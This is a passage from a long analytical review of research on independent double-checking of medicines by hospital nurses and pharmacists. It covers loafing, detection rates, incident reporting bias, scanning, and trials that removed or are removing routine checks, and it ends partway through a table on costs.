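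The trial with real nurses is the best guide, and it suggests that professional responsibility does not stop nurses from loafing, at least early in their careers. Students may therefore be a better model for new nurses than for senior ones.

Nurses' accountability also differs from the feedback that made Cymek's volunteers work harder, because those volunteers expected to learn how they had personally performed. Most medication errors cause no noticeable harm, so a nurse who misses one will usually never hear about it. If her colleague catches it, the record shows only two signatures and a correct dose. A nurse may feel deeply responsible for the patient and still not know how many errors she misses as a checker.

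## What nurses, policies and incident reports say about double-checking

Nurses can describe what goes wrong when they double-check, although they cannot count the errors they miss. For *Double checking medicines* (2008), Armitage reviewed 991 drug error reports and interviewed 40 health professionals at an acute hospital in northern England. The 34 who talked at length about double-checking thought staff did it inconsistently. Their explanations fell into four categories: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

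Reduced responsibility is close to the social loafing that the Berlin experiments measured, and automatic processing is close to Toft's involuntary automaticity. Deference differs from both because it can defeat a check even when the checker notices the error. The review by Zhao and colleagues includes interviews at a New Zealand children's hospital, where junior nurses were reluctant to challenge seniors. A junior nurse who suspects an error in a syringe that a senior prepared may therefore sign for it anyway.

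*Hospital-Based Views and Practices Related to Incident Reporting and Patient Safety* (Hewitt, 2015) draws on interviews that Hewitt and a colleague held with 85 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario between 2012 and 2014. Many of the staff brought up double-checking. One physician said that doctors do their best with their orders but know they will make mistakes and hope somebody else will catch them. Hewitt connects this attitude with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's idea that people who are short of time save some of it by trusting others to be thorough, an explanation that involves neither laziness nor rank. Relying on others in this way is reasonable for any one person, but it fails if everyone does it.

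### When a second nurse is hard to find

Ten of the 14 studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues looked at what affects whether nurses double-check. Nurses double-checked less often when colleagues interrupted them, when no second nurse was available, when the workload was heavy, or when they thought the risk was low. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% cited interruptions as a barrier, 83% cited staff shortages and workload, and 65% cited the lack of a second nurse.

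Whether nurses double-check also depends on where they are. Newly graduated nurses at an Australian hospital double-checked the preparation of designated medicines 97% of the time, but double-checked at the bedside only 80% of the time. Colleagues were already in the medication room, whereas a bedside check meant asking one to walk to the patient. But a check in the medication room can't catch the error if the nurse then goes to the wrong bed.

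In *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication* (Milic, Cameron and Jones, 2023), 29 intensive care nurses in four focus groups at one English organisation agreed that the biggest obstacle to a second check was having a patient in a side room, especially in isolation. A nurse inside has to attract a colleague's attention through the window. Some nurses prepared the bedtime drugs early so that a colleague could check them all together, but a doctor may change the prescription before bedtime. The hospital's software also scheduled morning medicines for 6 am, so everyone on the night shift needed a second checker at once.

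These factors predict whether a second nurse takes part, but they don't necessarily predict whether the pair finds errors. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check in both the Sydney observations and a Dutch interview study, but checks had no measurable benefit for early-career nurses in the 2026 trial. A hospital could therefore increase compliance mainly among the nurses who benefit least from checks.

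### Deciding dose by dose

The Dutch study shows what nurses do when they cannot check everything. Van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration*, interviewed 77 nurses on ten wards in nine hospitals. Dutch guidelines treat all injections and infusions as high-risk and require a second nurse to check them independently at the bedside. The nurses described four versions of this step:

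| What nurses do at administration | What the check can still achieve |
|---|---|
| A second nurse comes to the bedside, but the two share information to save time | It can prevent an error, though the first nurse may prime the second |
| The first nurse gives the drug alone | Nothing |
| A second nurse looks in afterwards, up to 30 minutes later | It can stop a wrong infusion, but cannot take back an injection |
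| Both nurses check at the change of shift | The same, usually later still |

Nurses who expected to skip the bedside check signed for it in advance, while a colleague was checking the preparation. Two signatures can therefore record a bedside check that never took place.

On eight of the ten wards, nurses decided whether to check by weighing up the risk, sometimes without being fully aware of it. They considered the patient's condition, the difficulty of the calculation, their familiarity with the drug, how much harm a mistake could do and whether a colleague was free. They made no such assessment where the guideline already specified which drugs needed a check. Similarly, nurses at two other Dutch hospitals said in *Double checking injectable medication administration* that they routinely did a digital check but made their own risk analysis before deciding on a physical one.

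This is a sensible way to use colleagues' limited time if nurses can tell which doses are risky. Suppose they ask for a check on 30% of doses, and those doses contain 60% of the errors. If a check works equally well on every error, they get 60% of the benefit of checking everything for 30% of the effort. If they pick doses no better than chance, they get only 30% of the benefit.

That sense of risk may be unreliable. A nurse who has misread an order usually feels no uncertainty about it, so she doesn't ask for a second person when one is most needed. Familiarity can also mislead. The intensive care nurses in the focus groups treated opioids and the anaesthetic propofol as routine, and sometimes approved them on a colleague's word. But propofol comes in 1% and 2% strengths, and picking up the wrong one halves or doubles the dose.

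Van Stralen and colleagues did not compare the nurses' judgements with the errors that occurred. Pandemic restrictions ruled out observation, and a contact person on each ward chose the interviewees, preferably nurses with differing views. The study is therefore good evidence that all four versions exist, but not of how common each one is.

### What hospitals put in their policies

Nurses have to make some of these decisions because their hospitals give them little guidance. For *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used freedom of information requests to obtain medicines policies from 94 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They could extract the data they needed from 82 trusts, all of which required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where a second person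 also guards against theft. The policies otherwise differed widely. For insulin, some trusts required a second practitioner for every dose, some only when the nurse drew it from a vial, and some let the patient act as the second checker.

An older survey seems to show that English hospitals have been retreating from double-checking. In 2011, McLeod, Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, asked chief pharmacists which drugs needed a double check in their hospitals:

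| Double check required for | Pharmacists' answers, 2011 | Written policies, requested in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous medicines | 85% | 77% |
| Children's doses | 83% | 78% |
| Intravenous fluids | 65% | 38% |
| Chemotherapy | 97% by injection, 75% by mouth | 59% |

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. A chief pharmacist knows about rules that appear only in a specialist document, but Halligan and colleagues could count only the rules in the documents trusts sent them, and some appendices were missing. It would be surprising if four in ten trusts let one nurse give chemotherapy without a second person checking it.

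Of the 82 policies, 63% stated that the check must be independent, but only 26% explained either how to do it or why independence matters. Halligan and colleagues suggest that vague policies may be one reason staff depart from them. Clearer wording might help, but it is unlikely to be enough. The Sydney nurses almost never checked independently, although their hospital's policy spelled out every step.

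The same researchers surveyed medication safety officers, who are often pharmacists, and 48 of 123 replied. Only 4% said staff always followed the double-checking policy, while 29% said most of the time and 33% some of the time. One officer complained that nurses ask a colleague to "check this morphine" instead of asking what the drug is. These officers don't do the checks themselves, so their answers are second-hand.

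Halligan and colleagues suspect that the lists of drugs differ because each trust has added to its own list after local accidents. The Ontario interviews partly support this. A nurse there recalled that after a catastrophic event the hospital's remedy was basically to have two nurses check things, and a neonatal nurse said the unit had added a third check for breast milk. Armitage found many errors that had got past a double check, but the action taken afterwards did not seem to include examining how the check had failed. A hospital that responds this way may keep adding checks without learning why the existing ones miss errors.

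### Incident reports keep the failures and lose the catches

Armitage's 991 reports cannot show how often double-checking fails, because that requires knowing how many errors the checks caught, and staff rarely report those. A nursing manager told Hewitt that errors caught just before a drug reaches the patient probably don't get into the reporting system. Another saw no reason to report a wrong prescription that a check had caught, because "no error has actually occurred". A pharmacy employee said that a mistake caught by the second check never led to a report, because the drug hadn't left the department.

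Incident reports are biased against double-checking because they include errors it missed but leave out most of the errors it caught. They also omit every error that both nurses missed and nobody noticed later. They can still show that a particular kind of error gets past two people, and a careful investigation could find out how.

Comparing the number of reports between hospitals is even riskier. In the Italian survey *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked only high-alert drugs were the most likely to report frequent errors. Units with no second check were less likely to do so, so a lack of checking is unlikely to be the cause.

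The errors may have led to the checks, rather than the reverse. The researchers sent out the questionnaire in 2022 and 2023 but asked about errors in 2020, so a unit that had many errors that year had time to introduce checks on its most dangerous drugs. Another explanation, suggested in the survey's discussion section, is that selective checks are better at detecting errors and so produce more reports. That could be true if nurses who must check everything do it too mechanically to find many errors. But staff would also have to report the errors they caught, which people in Ontario seldom did.

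Differences in reporting habits remain the most likely explanation. Units with an electronic reporting system had 4.75 times the odds of reporting five or more errors, and units that allowed anonymous reports had 3.1 times the odds. Anonymity presumably increases the number of errors reported, not the number made. Region mattered even more, and 77% of northern units reported five or more errors, compared with 19% in the south and islands. If most of the units that checked only high-alert drugs were in the north, region alone could account for nearly the whole gap. The researchers analysed one factor at a time, so their results cannot rule this out. About 80% of the units also had no annual error report, so many of the counts were estimates made two or three years later.

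### Why nurses trust a check that misses errors

Despite the problems they describe, nurses think highly of double-checking. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed oncology nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 274 of 389 replied. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as agreement:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I'm convinced of the benefits of the double check as we do it here | 94% |
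| I'm certain that I do the double check correctly | 96% |
| I'm confident that I detect every important inconsistency | 83% |
| Two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check | 45% |
| In everyday practice, the double check is often superficial routine | 28% |
| We make too many checks | 7% |

Nurses who saw more limitations in double-checking were only slightly less likely to believe that it works. Belief was about one point lower among nurses at the top of the limitations scale than among those at the bottom. Years of experience and hours spent with patients made no noticeable difference to that belief.

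Some of these answers are compatible. A safety measure can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, as seat belts do. Fifteen percent of the nurses said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said that some colleagues did. The difference need not be self-flattery, because many nurses can notice the same careless colleague. But it is hard to believe that 83% of nurses detect every important inconsistency. None of the chemotherapy nurses in the Toronto simulation found an inappropriate order, and the pairs that Hannou and colleagues assessed in Lausanne typically performed only one of the seven parts of a double check.

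The nurses may be sincere, because a missed error usually looks the same as a correct dose. Suppose that first checkers let through 50 wrong doses and second checkers catch 34% of them, as the totals from the 2026 trial suggest. Suppose also that somebody later discovers three of the errors that both nurses missed:

| What happened to the wrong dose | Number | Do the nurses learn of it? | Does it reach the incident system? |
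|---|---|---|---|
| The second nurse caught it | 17 | Yes | Seldom |
| Both missed it, and somebody noticed later | 3 | Usually | Often |
| Both missed it, and nobody noticed | 30 | No | No |

As far as the nurses can tell, the second check caught 17 of 20 errors, or 85%. A manager who reads the incident reports sees three failures and hardly any successes. Neither the nurses nor the manager can work out from this that the true detection rate is 34%. More experience doesn't correct the nurses' estimate, because they keep seeing catches and misses in the same misleading proportion.

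A long run of checks that find no errors is just as ambiguous. ISMP notes that some people question the value of double-checking because they rarely find mistakes. Others could take the same experience as proof that their ward is safe. Neither conclusion is justified without knowing how many errors there were to find.

Nurses can report how they carried out a check much more reliably than they can report the errors they missed. They know whether a colleague was free, whether they told the colleague the dose before the check and whether they signed early. Admitting to a shortcut could get them into trouble, so they are more likely to understate such lapses than to exaggerate them. Nurses in the intensive care focus groups admitted to several, even though the pharmacists leading the discussion also investigated medication incidents.

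Nurses may also value the check for reasons unrelated to detecting errors. In the Swiss survey, 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and about half agreed that the double check shares responsibility. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that part of its value may be emotional, which would matter to someone who handles toxic drugs every day. But that relief could also make a nurse less careful, and Armitage's interviewees gave a similar effect, reduced responsibility, as a reason why double checks fail.

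## Pharmacy studies: checking medicines before they leave the dispensary

Nurses seldom learn of the errors they miss, but in a hospital pharmacy researchers can inspect the medicines again after the check and count the remaining errors. In *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006) describe dispensing at a large American teaching hospital. A technician took the ordered items from the shelves, and a pharmacist later inspected them and sent back any that were wrong. About three-quarters of American hospitals used a similar process.

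The items often wait for the checker in a separate area, as Alsulami and colleagues point out, so the two people need not speak. This removes the spoken cue that primes many checks on wards. But the task is also different, because two nurses verify the same dose, whereas in the pharmacy one person makes up the item and another verifies it. A pharmacy detection rate therefore usually measures how often a single checker finds someone else's mistakes.

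The checker mostly compares a finished product with an order. At a Vancouver hospital that Klammer and Ensom (1994) studied in *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking*, the checker looked at the drug, its form, the dose, the expiry date, the number of tablets and the warning labels. Ward pharmacists, who reviewed each patient's medicines daily, judged whether the drug suited the patient.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

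Jennifer Cina and colleagues made the most useful count, observing 140,755 doses over seven months in the same American pharmacy that Poon's team studied. Technicians got 5,075 of the doses wrong, and pharmacists caught 4,016 of those errors and missed 1,059. These figures come from *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality.

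| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that were wrong before the check | 5,075 ÷ 140,755 | 3.6% |
| Errors that the pharmacists caught | 4,016 ÷ 5,075 | 79% |
| Doses that were correct after the check | 139,696 ÷ 140,755 | 99.25% |

"Highly accurate" in AHRQ's title refers to the last row. But 96.4% of the doses were correct before a pharmacist checked them, so most of that accuracy came from the technicians.

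If technicians in another pharmacy got only 0.5% of doses wrong and the pharmacist initialed every item without looking, 99.5% of doses would be correct after the "check", even though the pharmacist caught no errors. Using that figure to measure checking would rank this pharmacist above the pharmacists who caught 79% of errors.

Even the 79% is probably a little high, because the researchers who counted the missed errors could have overlooked some. If they also found only 79% of the errors that were left, the pharmacists missed about 1,340 and caught 75% of the total. But pharmacists may have done better with the most dangerous errors. A panel of physicians judged 26 errors to be potentially life-threatening, and the pharmacists missed only two life-threatening errors. If the 26 came from all 5,075 errors, the pharmacists caught 92% of them, though with so few errors the difference from 79%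 could be chance.

### Where the 95% comes from

ISMP traces the 95% detection rate in the multiplication argument to two sources. One is a 1998 study in which Campbell and a colleague used process control charts, which plot an error rate over time so that unusual changes stand out. According to ISMP, an independent double check found 95% of dispensing errors, reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Since 0.25% is exactly 5% of 5%, it looks more like a calculated figure than a count of the remaining errors.

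The other source is the work of Tony Grasha, a psychologist at the University of Cincinnati. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) reports that checkers found 93% to 97% of the errors planted in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts. This is a true detection rate, but planted errors need not involve the confusing packaging behind many real ones.

An earlier Pharmacy Times column on Grasha's research, *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002), instead applies the 95% figure to pharmacists who recheck their own work. It reports that each further check found 95% of the errors that the previous one missed. That is hard to believe, because errors that survive one check ought to be harder to find than errors in unchecked work. If pharmacists did catch 95% of their own errors, other people could do only slightly better, yet the 2003 column reports that people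 are significantly better at spotting other people's mistakes than their own. The 2002 column also reports that periodic self-checking reduced errors by only 21%, which fits a 95% detection rate only if the pharmacists rechecked about a fifth of their work.

Another result from the same research counts against the 95% figure. Community pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions that were waiting for collection, and 4.2% contained an error. If an earlier check had caught 95% of the errors, about 84% of the prescriptions would have been wrong before that check, which is implausibly high. Either the pharmacies did not routinely check prescriptions or their checks caught far fewer errors than the simulations suggest.

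ISMP's table reports this result as double checks identifying "4.2% of errors not detected prior to dispensing", but the 4.2% is a share of prescriptions, not errors. Others have also repeated the 95% figure without much scrutiny. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) states that checkers miss about 5% of errors, but also that double-checking reduces medication errors by about 30%, whereas a check that missed only 5% would reduce them by 95%.

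Detection may also vary with workload and time on shift. In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002) trained 102 college-age people to look for errors in either 72 or 120 simulated prescriptions over two hours. With the heavier workload, detection fell modestly, varied considerably, and was poor for data-entry mistakes. ISMP reports that neither workload nor time on shift affected detection in Grasha's planted-error work. According to the 2002 Pharmacy Times column, however, pharmacists found fewer of their own mistakes the longer they had worked without a break.

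For a real pharmacy, the 79% from Cina's recount is a better starting point than the 95%. At 79%, the checker misses 21% of errors, about four times as many as at 95%.

### Technicians as final checkers

Several hospitals have tested whether a trained technician can replace the pharmacist as the final checker, mostly by measuring the errors that remained after the check. At the Vancouver hospital, Klammer and Ensom compared two weeks of checking by pharmacists with two weeks by a technician. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) compared 29 pharmacists with 39 certified technicians at two hospitals in Los Angeles County. *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program* (Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet, 1995) used seven months of error reports from the wards supplied by a psychiatric hospital's pharmacy in British Columbia.

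| Study | Wrong after pharmacists checked | Wrong after technicians checked |
|---|---|---|
| Klammer and Ensom, packaged doses | 1.0% (20 of 1,960) | 0.3% (6 of 2,376) |
| Klammer and Ensom, intravenous medicines | 0.1% (2 of 2,617) | 0.1% (3 of 2,560) |
| Ambrose and colleagues | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Paluck and colleagues | 0.015% (23 of 154,132) | 0.018% (10 of 54,460) |

Technicians did at least about as well as pharmacists in every row. In California, the pharmacists' accuracy of 99.52% was below the 99.8% minimum that the hospitals set for technicians. The results make sense if the job is only to compare a packet with an order, which doesn't use most of what a pharmacist knows. The technicians had also recently trained for this one task.

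These figures are not detection rates, because nobody reported how many errors the items contained before the check. They are consistent with very different detection rates. If 3.6% of the Californian doses were wrong at first, as in Cina's pharmacy, the pharmacists caught 87% of the errors and the technicians 97%. If only 0.5% were wrong, the pharmacists caught 4% and the technicians 78%.

The Vancouver comparison has further weaknesses. It compared several pharmacists with a single technician, and they all knew that the researchers were assessing them. It also gives little information about dangerous mistakes, because all but two of the pharmacists' 20 errors were wrong quantities or problems with warning labels, and three of the technician's six were missing initials.

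Paluck and colleagues' error rates are far lower than the others because they counted only the problems that ward staff noticed and reported to the pharmacy, and they concede that this log probably missed some errors. Their certification test was better designed, since each candidate had to check medicines for six wards, with three or four planted errors in each. But the hospital still set the pass mark as an accuracy rate, at two errors per 1,200 strips of medicine. A candidate who missed all 24 planted errors in 1,200 strips would have failed but still scored 98%.

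Swain and Guttmann would have expected two technicians to miss the same errors more often than a technician and a pharmacist, because two technicians are closer in training and status. The comparisons show no sign of this, but without detection rates they were unlikely to show it even if it were true.

### The fall from 9.8 reported errors a year to 6

In January 1996 a children's hospital in Glasgow began to require two people to check everything its pharmacy dispensed. According to Alsulami and colleagues, 18 dispensing errors were reported in the 22 months before the change (9.8 a year) and 21 in the 43 months after it (6 a year). The later rate is 0.60 times the earlier one, but with so few reports the 95% interval is roughly 0.32 to 1.12, so chance could account for the difference.

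Alsulami and colleagues doubt the result because staff evidently left many errors unreported. Poon and colleagues write that a busy hospital pharmacy may let through more than 100 undetected dispensing errors a day. Their hospital was much bigger, but its size can't explain the gap between 100 errors a day and ten a year.

It is unclear whether changes in reporting explain the fall. A month after the new rule, the hospital made its error form less punitive, and staff then reported more medication errors overall. The share of reports that involved dispensing errors fell from 30% (18 of 60) to 16% (21 of 135). Reporting alone could have caused this if staff became less willing to report the pharmacy's mistakes, or much more willing to report everyone else's. The second is quite possible, since the new form was meant to encourage people to admit their errors. The Glasgow figures are therefore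 weak evidence that the second check helped, and they can't show what share of errors it caught, because nobody counted how many it caught.

### Does working apart make the checks independent?

If pharmacists miss 5% of planted errors but 21% of real ones, one reason may be that whatever misled the technician also misleads the pharmacist. On Swain and Guttmann's scale, a checker who would miss 5% of errors alone misses 18.6% at the "moderate" level of dependence, which is close to what Cina found. The comparison is crude because the two figures come from different places and cover different mixtures of errors. But it suggests that checking in a separate room at a later time doesn't make the checker's misses independent of the technician's mistakes.

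The ward nurse who handles the medicine next is even further removed, working in a different profession and another part of the hospital, usually hours later. Yet nurses intercept only about a third of the dispensing errors that leave the pharmacy, according to earlier research that Poon and colleagues cite, whereas single nurses in the 2026 trial found 66% of planted errors. Again, the errors that had already got past other people seem to have been much harder to find, although nurses may be unable to see some dispensing errors.

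Pharmacists caught 79% of errors, far more than the 34% estimated for second nurses in the 2026 trial, but working apart from the technician may have little to do with the difference. The pharmacist checks items straight from the person who filled them, while the second nurse can catch only errors that another checker has missed. None of these studies compared pharmacists working beside the technician with pharmacists in another room.

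There is some evidence that time away from a task helps people find their own mistakes. The 2002 Pharmacy Times column reports that pharmacists checked their own work more effectively after a short break or a change of task.

### Barcode scanning and the second person

A scanner reads the code on the packet, so it can distinguish medicines with similar packaging. Poon and colleagues measured errors in their hospital's pharmacy, in 115,164 doses before it introduced scanning and 253,984 doses afterwards. They looked mainly at the errors that scanning should prevent: the wrong drug, strength or form, and expired medicines.

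| How the pharmacy used scanning | Change in these errors | Change in those that could harm a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Staff scanned every dose | Down 96% | Down 97% |
| A storage machine directed staff to the drug, and they scanned one dose per batch | Down 93% | Down 86% |
| Staff took the drug from ordinary shelves and scanned one dose per batch | Down 60% | Up 2.4-fold |

When staff scanned only one dose from a batch taken off the shelves, the rest of the batch could still contain a different drug. All 13 potentially life-threatening errors of these kinds after the change occurred when only one dose was scanned, and some involved heparin. Wrong doses in a batch tend to occur together, so the 13 errors may stem from only a few mix-ups. When a code was hard to read, some technicians also bypassed the scanner by copying and pasting the number into the computer.

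With scanning in place, pharmacists in this pharmacy still inspected everything, so the figures describe scanning and a human check together. Poon and colleagues warn about over-reliance on technology. Pharmacists may have looked less carefully at a batch that had already passed the scanner, but the study can't show whether they did.

Scanning also leaves some work for a person. Dispensing errors of all kinds fell by only 36%, from 0.88% to 0.57% of doses, because scanning doesn't detect a wrong quantity or a missing warning label. Among items from the ordinary shelves, potentially harmful errors that scanning doesn't detect became 13.5 times as common, because staff left off labels warning against giving a potassium chloride solution through a peripheral vein, such as one in the arm.

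The more errors a machine prevents, the fewer the human checker sees. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* reports that the errors staff caught before a medicine left the pharmacy fell from 0.204% of items (about one in 490) to 0.044% (about one in 2,300) after robots took over much of the dispensing. Wrong-strength errors fell from 83 to none, as one would expect if the robots picked the right packet, though fewer catches could in principle also mean worse checking. When errors are this rare, a checker may be more likely to miss the few that remain.

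## What happened when hospitals strengthened or removed the check

When nurses skip double checks, or do them together instead of independently, a hospital can enforce the rule or drop it. Few hospitals have published measured results of either choice. Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found four programmes that tried to make nurses double-check more often.

### Four programmes to raise compliance

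| Programme | How researchers measured checking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-signature stickers for insulin, two American rehabilitation units, 2006 | Signatures on patients' charts | 35% (65 of 187) | 72% (167 of 230) |
| Re-education and a written procedure, Malaysian neonatal intensive care unit, 2005 to 2006 | Covert observation | 79.3% (149 of 188) | 4.7% (8 of 169) |
| Two-person verification of infusion pumps, American children's imaging service, 2014 to 2015 | A data collector's running record | 0% | 90% |
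| Compulsory check before barcode scanning, Chinese hospital with 3,200 beds, from 2013 | Inspections and nursing records | Not given | 100% |

In the insulin programme, a nurse who had checked a colleague's dose signed a half-inch sticker, and the colleague put it on the patient's diabetes chart. The hospital also trained staff and put up "Stick to it" signs. About four weeks later, the share of doses with a second signature had doubled, but nurses may not have checked any more insulin than before. The sticker made checks easier to record, so the increase may have come from checks that nurses were already doing but not signing for. The second audit would also have counted a dose as checked if a nurse signed the sticker without looking at the syringe.

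The Chinese hospital's 100% figure has the same weakness. It is very unlikely that staff at a hospital that size went years without one lapse, and some of the Dutch nurses signed for bedside checks that never took place. Inspectors also visited the Chinese wards, but staff are likely to follow the rules when they see an inspector.

The worst result came from covert observation, which avoids these problems. Observers in the Malaysian unit watched two weeks of doses in February 2005 and two more a year later, after lectures, feedback and posters. The share of calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79.3% to 4.7%. The researchers blamed a shortage of free colleagues and a reluctance to interrupt them.

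Those obstacles could explain a low rate, but hardly such a steep fall. The abstract of *A quality assurance study on the administration of medication by nurses* (2009) states that nurses "still did not" get a countercheck for 94% of doses, as if the rate had been low all along. Perhaps the observers scored the step differently the second time. In the first round, they recorded the countercheck separately from having another nurse witness the administration, which nurses omitted for 95% of doses. If the observers later treated the two steps as one, that would explain the apparent fall.

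Medication errors in the unit fell significantly after the re-education, even though nurses rarely got a countercheck. This doesn't show that counterchecks are useless, because all 59 errors in the first round were doses given at the wrong time, which checking a calculation can't prevent.

The pump programme is the most likely of the four to have changed what staff did. Subramanyam, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016), in *Infusion Medication Error Reduction by Two-Person Verification*, describe 24 rounds of small changes. The team dropped stickers because staff resisted them, and eventually built the check into the pause before a procedure, so the second person was already in the room, whereas the Malaysian nurses had to fetch one. Verification stayed at 90% without delaying cases, and staff corrected four programming errors before the drug reached a child. Others have reported that intercepted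 errors in the same project fell from four a month to one, which is hard to reconcile with a total of four. Nobody counted the errors that both people missed.

All four results are about whether a second person took part, not whether that person worked separately. Independent checks were rare on the Sydney wards, but a programme based on counting signatures would have had almost nothing to improve there.

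### Ending mandatory checks in a Michigan intensive care unit

Over five years, staff at the children's hospital in Michigan had completed at least four projects to improve compliance with the double-check, but error rates had not changed appreciably. After another error in the paediatric intensive care unit in summer 2019, Konwinski and colleagues began to question whether the check was worth doing.

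When a nurse scanned a listed drug, the hospital's software locked the computer until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32, and documenting the dose took at least another five. Such a lock guarantees a complete set of signatures, but it also pressures the second nurse to sign quickly, because her colleague can't use the computer until she does.

A pediatric intensive care unit that had introduced independent double checks later went back to single checks, except for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) compared the two periods, which together covered 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. It found no significant difference in reported medication events, length of stay or deaths. A double check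 took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94.

Reported events are a weak outcome here because the change removed one of the people most likely to notice an error. Suppose that nurses make 100 errors in each period, and that staff report one in ten of the errors they catch and one in 20 of those that reach a patient:

| | With a second nurse | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by the second nurse | 20 | 0 |
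| Errors that reach patients | 80 | 100 |
| Reports | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 |

Error reports fall slightly while a quarter more errors reach patients. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on whether anyone reports errors, but they depend mostly on how ill the children are. If 3% of the patients died, there would be about 130 deaths, and nobody could identify two or three extra deaths caused by missed errors.

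The ability to detect a rise also depends more on the number of events than on the number of doses. If staff reported an event for one dose in 100, and the doses were split evenly, each period had about 190 events, enough to reveal a rise of about a third. If they reported one for every 1,000 doses, each period had about 19, and reports would have had to more than double for the researchers to be fairly sure of detecting the increase.

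In 2021 the team reported that the error rate fell from 1.21% before the change to 0.78% in the year after it, but the longer study found no significant difference. The early fall may have been temporary, or the two analyses may have counted errors differently. Some improvement was likely even without the change, because the hospital acted after an error had drawn attention to the unit, and error rates tend to fall after an unusually bad period.

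A before-and-after design also can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes. The switch came between the summers of 2019 and 2020, so the single-check period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed both the patients and the staffing. Nurses had also just attended sessions on how people relax when a colleague will check their work, which may have made them more careful for a while. A similar unit that kept double-checking over the same months would have helped to rule out these explanations.

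Support for single-checking rose from 58% to 91% after the presentation, before the nurses had tried the new rule, and was 94% at the end of the study. The survey therefore mostly measured how persuasive the presentation was.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) suggests that the second nurse had few errors left to catch because computers now calculate doses and scanners compare the drug with the order. It also suggests that the long searches and locked screens may have caused errors. If so, ending the check removed a source of errors as well as a safeguard, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A hospital without scanners, or with a less obstructive double-check, might get a different result.

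Even with these weaknesses, the study is evidence against a large benefit. If double checks had been stopping many serious errors in this unit, some sign of those errors should have appeared after the checks ended. But this evidence applies only to the checks that nurses there actually did, which may seldom have been independent.

### The English plan to remove routine checks

British researchers are preparing a stronger test in a programme with £2.26 million of public funding. One part, an observation study in three hospital trusts, received a favourable ethics opinion in July 2025. According to the Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs*, the researchers want to learn which errors double checks identify and which occur despite them. The Swiss and Sydney teams each had figures for only one of these two groups of errors, so this study could give the first detection rate from real wards.

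The next study, SAM-I (Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention), will end routine double-checking in six clinical services at three trusts. Fylan and colleagues issued the current protocol in June 2026. According to its August listing in ISRCTN (2026), a public register of clinical studies, SAM-I was due to start recruiting in September 2026 and finish in April 2028.

Each service will change its policy so that one nurse checks by default, and will remove the requirement for a second signature from its prescribing software. Nurses will learn a standard way to check alone, and managers will promise not to blame them for errors. Newly qualified and agency nurses can use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares and checks the dose alone but asks a colleague about a particular point, such as a hard calculation.

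This arrangement is consistent with one finding of the 2026 simulation trial, that early-career nurses gained nothing from an independent double check. Experienced nurses did benefit, but the new policy will no longer require the check for them. They may lose little in practice, because Fylan and colleagues expect that most of the checks the policy removes are hurried and primed.

SAM-I is a feasibility study, designed to test whether wards can make the change and whether researchers can measure the results. It can't show that the change is safe. In each period, before and after the change, observers expect to see about 30 doses per ward that would have needed a double check under the old rules, or about 180 in total. If 10% of the doses in the first period contained an error, that would be 18 errors, and a rise to 27 in the second could easily be due to chance. The researchers plan no statistical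 tests.

In this study, the research nurse who watches a dose will also compare it with the patient's record afterwards, whereas the Sydney team kept those jobs separate. Combining them matters little while the researchers are testing their methods, but it could bias a definitive trial because the observers will know whether the ward has dropped double-checking. The researchers are also openly promoting the change. Their training materials stress the disadvantages of double-checking, and staff will see a video in which a senior national figure endorses single checks. As in Michigan, a rise in nurses' support would be hard to interpret.

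### How many extra errors would be acceptable?

The definitive trial will be a randomised non-inferiority trial, which will test whether single-checking increases errors by less than a margin the researchers set in advance. To help set that margin, Fylan and colleagues will hold one workshop with five or six health professionals and another with five or six patients and members of the public. They will ask participants how many extra errors they would accept in return for faster treatment and more nursing time, then combine the answers with observed error rates.

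The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If nurses make an error in 10% of doses, ruling out a rise of two percentage points would take about 3,500 doses in each group, and ruling out a rise of one point about 14,000. These figures assume an 80% chance of ruling out the rise if the two methods are equally safe. A trial that assigns whole wards to one method or the other would need more doses, because those on the same ward tend to resemble each other.

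A margin for all errors could also hide a rise in the most serious ones. If a labelling mistake and a tenfold overdose of heparin each count as one error, heparin overdoses could double while the total stays well within the margin. The researchers also plan to collect incident reports that include the level of harm, but those will miss many of the errors that nobody notices.

### What double-checking costs

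The best-known cost estimates come from the Sydney observations, but publications give different figures for the same hospital:

| Source | Daily workload | Second nurse's time per day | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
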